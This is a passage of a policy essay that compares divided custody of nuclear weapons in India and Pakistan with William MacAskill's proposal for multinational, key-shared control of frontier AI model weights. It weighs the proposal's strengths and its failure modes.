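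Better hardware could make the encryption useful for longer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes model locking, in which chips would encrypt the weights during training so that nobody could use the finished model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to encrypt weights so that only specified chips can read them. The founders would then know everywhere the model could run. But such chips would probably not withstand a physical attack unless they were substantially hardened, and a government that had seized a data centre would be well placed to attack the chips inside.

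MacAskill doesn't specify whether a single leader could use the shutdown switches alone. If all nine had to agree, the switches would be useless against the United States. If any one leader could act alone, mistakes would be more common. If each country had a 1 per cent chance per year of shutting the data centres down by mistake or out of spite, there would be at least one such shutdown in about 9 per cent of years (1 − 0.99⁹). Requiring any two or three leaders to act together would reduce that risk, and the switches would still work against the United States.

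He suspects that the United States wouldn't accept the switches. As a more acceptable alternative, he suggests that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy them if it thinks others have broken the agreement. The United States would still have its own chips after other founders destroyed theirs, and it would need only one server's worth to run a stolen copy. A founder would also be more reluctant to destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware than to turn it off.

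If one founder permanently loses its share under the six-of-nine rule, the chance of satisfying a proper request falls only from 99.2 to 96.2 per cent. A second loss lowers it to 85 per cent and a third to 53 per cent, while a fourth would make the key impossible to recover. The remaining founders should therefore replace a lost share quickly, which any six of them could do by Shamir's method. But they would have to agree on who receives it, and giving it to another close follower of the United States would weaken the protection.

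Outsiders would find it hard to detect a breach. Members would promise not to train models above 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval, and inspectors could look for the large data centres that such training needs. MacAskill calls for very strong information security but offers no way to prove that a member has not kept a copy of a model.

### India, Pakistan and the proposal compared

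The table applies the six questions to India's older reported arrangement, to Pakistan and to MacAskill's plan.

| Question | India, 1990s and 2000s | Pakistan | MacAskill's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the custodians divide? | Core, assembly and delivery system | Warhead parts at several sites, and launchers | Encrypted weights, and control of the data centres |
| Which groups suffice? | Atomic energy department, defence laboratories and a launch unit | Strategic Plans Division and a launch unit, perhaps under one commander | Any six founders with the encrypted file and enough chips |
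| Who appoints and can replace the custodians? | The prime minister and the defence ministry | Mainly the army; the prime minister appoints the top commander on the army chief's recommendation | Each founding government, for its own share |
| Do they consent once or every time? | Once, when they hand over the parts | Once, when the sites release the parts | Once, at decryption; the switches can stop later use |
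| What if a custodian is lost? | No assembly without spare parts and staff | Headquarters can send new staff, but needs a spare part if the site is destroyed | Any three can drop out; after a fourth loss the model stays locked |
| How would outsiders detect a breach? | Satellite images, leaks and official statements | The same, with less official information | Signs of large training runs; no method for copies |

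The arrangements differ most in who can replace the custodians. In Pakistan, the army chief may soon be able to discharge them himself. News Makers' *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026* (2026) reports that both houses of parliament passed two defence bills on 20 August 2026. One amends the law on the National Command Authority, and the other sets out the powers of the Chief of Defence Forces, a post that the army chief also holds. ETV Bharat's *Pakistan's National Assembly Passes 2 Bills Related To Military, Nuclear Command Structure* (2026) describes a draft under which he could discharge or retain anyone subject to military law, except people appointed under Article 243 of the constitution. That article covers the most senior commands and probably includes the new nuclear commander. The officers who run the storage sites would not be exempt, so if one refused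 an improper order from the army chief, the army chief could replace him with someone more willing. The Quint expects the army chief to become deputy chairman of the National Command Authority, while the prime minister remains its chairman.

In India, the prime minister could replace an atomic energy official who refused to release a core, so divided custody does more to prevent a plot by military officers than to restrain a determined prime minister.

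MacAskill's plan does better on this question. An American president can't dismiss a Dutch or Japanese official, and the draft treaty gives no founder the power to replace another's custodian. The United States would have to persuade or pressure a foreign government, which would probably take longer and attract more attention than replacing a subordinate.

### Where weights and weapons differ

Because a thief can copy weights, custodians can lose control of a model while still holding their parts of it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could reproduce the model's abilities without repeating the research behind them, remove the safeguards and distribute the altered model widely. After that, the custodians' refusal would stop only the official copy.

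Hardware might make model weights more like a physical object. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a purpose-built device with very few outside connections, because even the best existing protected environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. An inspector could count these devices and check their seals, as a nuclear inspector might check vaults. But the count would be reassuring only if nobody had copied the weights before they went into the device.

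One technique closely resembles a removable core. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes how engineers can find a small set of weights that a model is particularly sensitive to and alter them until the model is useless. The original values are the key. A custodian could keep them, much as the Atomic Energy Commission kept its nuclear capsules, while a company stored the rest of the model. However, restoring the values makes the whole model work again, and the company could then keep them.

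Custodians who hold shares of a decryption key can no longer block the use of an AI model once its weights are readable, just as India's nuclear scientists can no longer block the use of a warhead once it is joined to its delivery system. A government can separate the two again and return the warhead to storage, but the founders of an AI custody arrangement can't confirm that an operator has deleted every readable copy of the weights.

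Custodians of an AI model also face different pressures from custodians of warheads, because a nuclear weapon deters an enemy without anyone firing it, while a commercial model has to run every day. In MacAskill's plan, members receive profits in proportion to their investment, so a founder that withheld consent would reduce its own income along with everyone else's. The founders would be under constant pressure to consent in advance or leave the decision to software.

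One advantage of frequent use is that the custodians get the practice India's staff seem to have lacked in 1999. Founders who had to renew a model's permission every month would soon discover a broken connection or an official who didn't answer the telephone, probably before an emergency.

Dividing a model by layers has no close nuclear equivalent, because the custodians can still refuse after use has begun. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version for treaties, in which an internationally monitored data centre would run one small but crucial layer and a country could run the rest on unmonitored computers. Other founders could restrain the United States in the same way after they had allowed a model to run. But they would have to keep the layer secret, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that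 the extra cost of splitting a model can make it less competitive with ordinary services.

### The case for and against the nuclear precedent

The case for using the nuclear precedent rests mainly on how organizations behave. Who can give orders to whom matters more than whether the separated parts are plutonium or model weights. Civilians lost custody of American nuclear cores through a series of limited transfers, each with its own military justification, before anyone formally ended the arrangement. A council of founders could lose control of a model in the same way, by giving one data centre standing permission to decrypt it, then another, until all had it. Pakistan's dispersed sites do little to restrain someone who can command all of them, and dividing control among nine founders does little if five always act together.

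The switch to sealed-pit weapons was made for other reasons, but it left civilians with no core to hold back. AI developers could similarly remove a veto without meaning to if they built their services around constant access to a readable model. Founders who wanted to keep a veto would have to take part in those engineering decisions early, while changes were still easy.

No nuclear custodian is publicly known to have prevented an improper attack by refusing to release a part. AI designers can therefore use the nuclear record to identify ways divided custody might fail, but not to estimate how often it works.

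Nuclear custody also relied heavily on scarcity. An air force without a core couldn't quickly make one, whereas a government without its share of a key might train a comparable model or steal one from another developer. MacAskill tries to recreate scarcity by having members stop advanced training outside the project, but a country that didn't join could continue. His plan offers profits and access to AI services to countries that agree to stop, and excludes the rest from AI-related trade, so its custody rules depend on those incentives as well as on encryption.

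Secrecy also makes the nuclear lessons less certain. SIPRI describes nuclear-armed states as increasingly secretive, and France announced in March 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its stockpile. Designers who copy a nuclear arrangement may therefore be copying an incomplete or outdated account of it.

Even a government that trusted the precedent might not want divided custody. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a different US-led partnership, which could transfer the whole trained model to licensed organizations in participating states. These organizations could adapt the model to local needs and run it with less delay. Each could also run it without the others' cooperation, so no ally could be cut off and none could stop another's misuse. A country that fears losing access more than it fears misuse by its partners could reasonably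 choose a complete copy.
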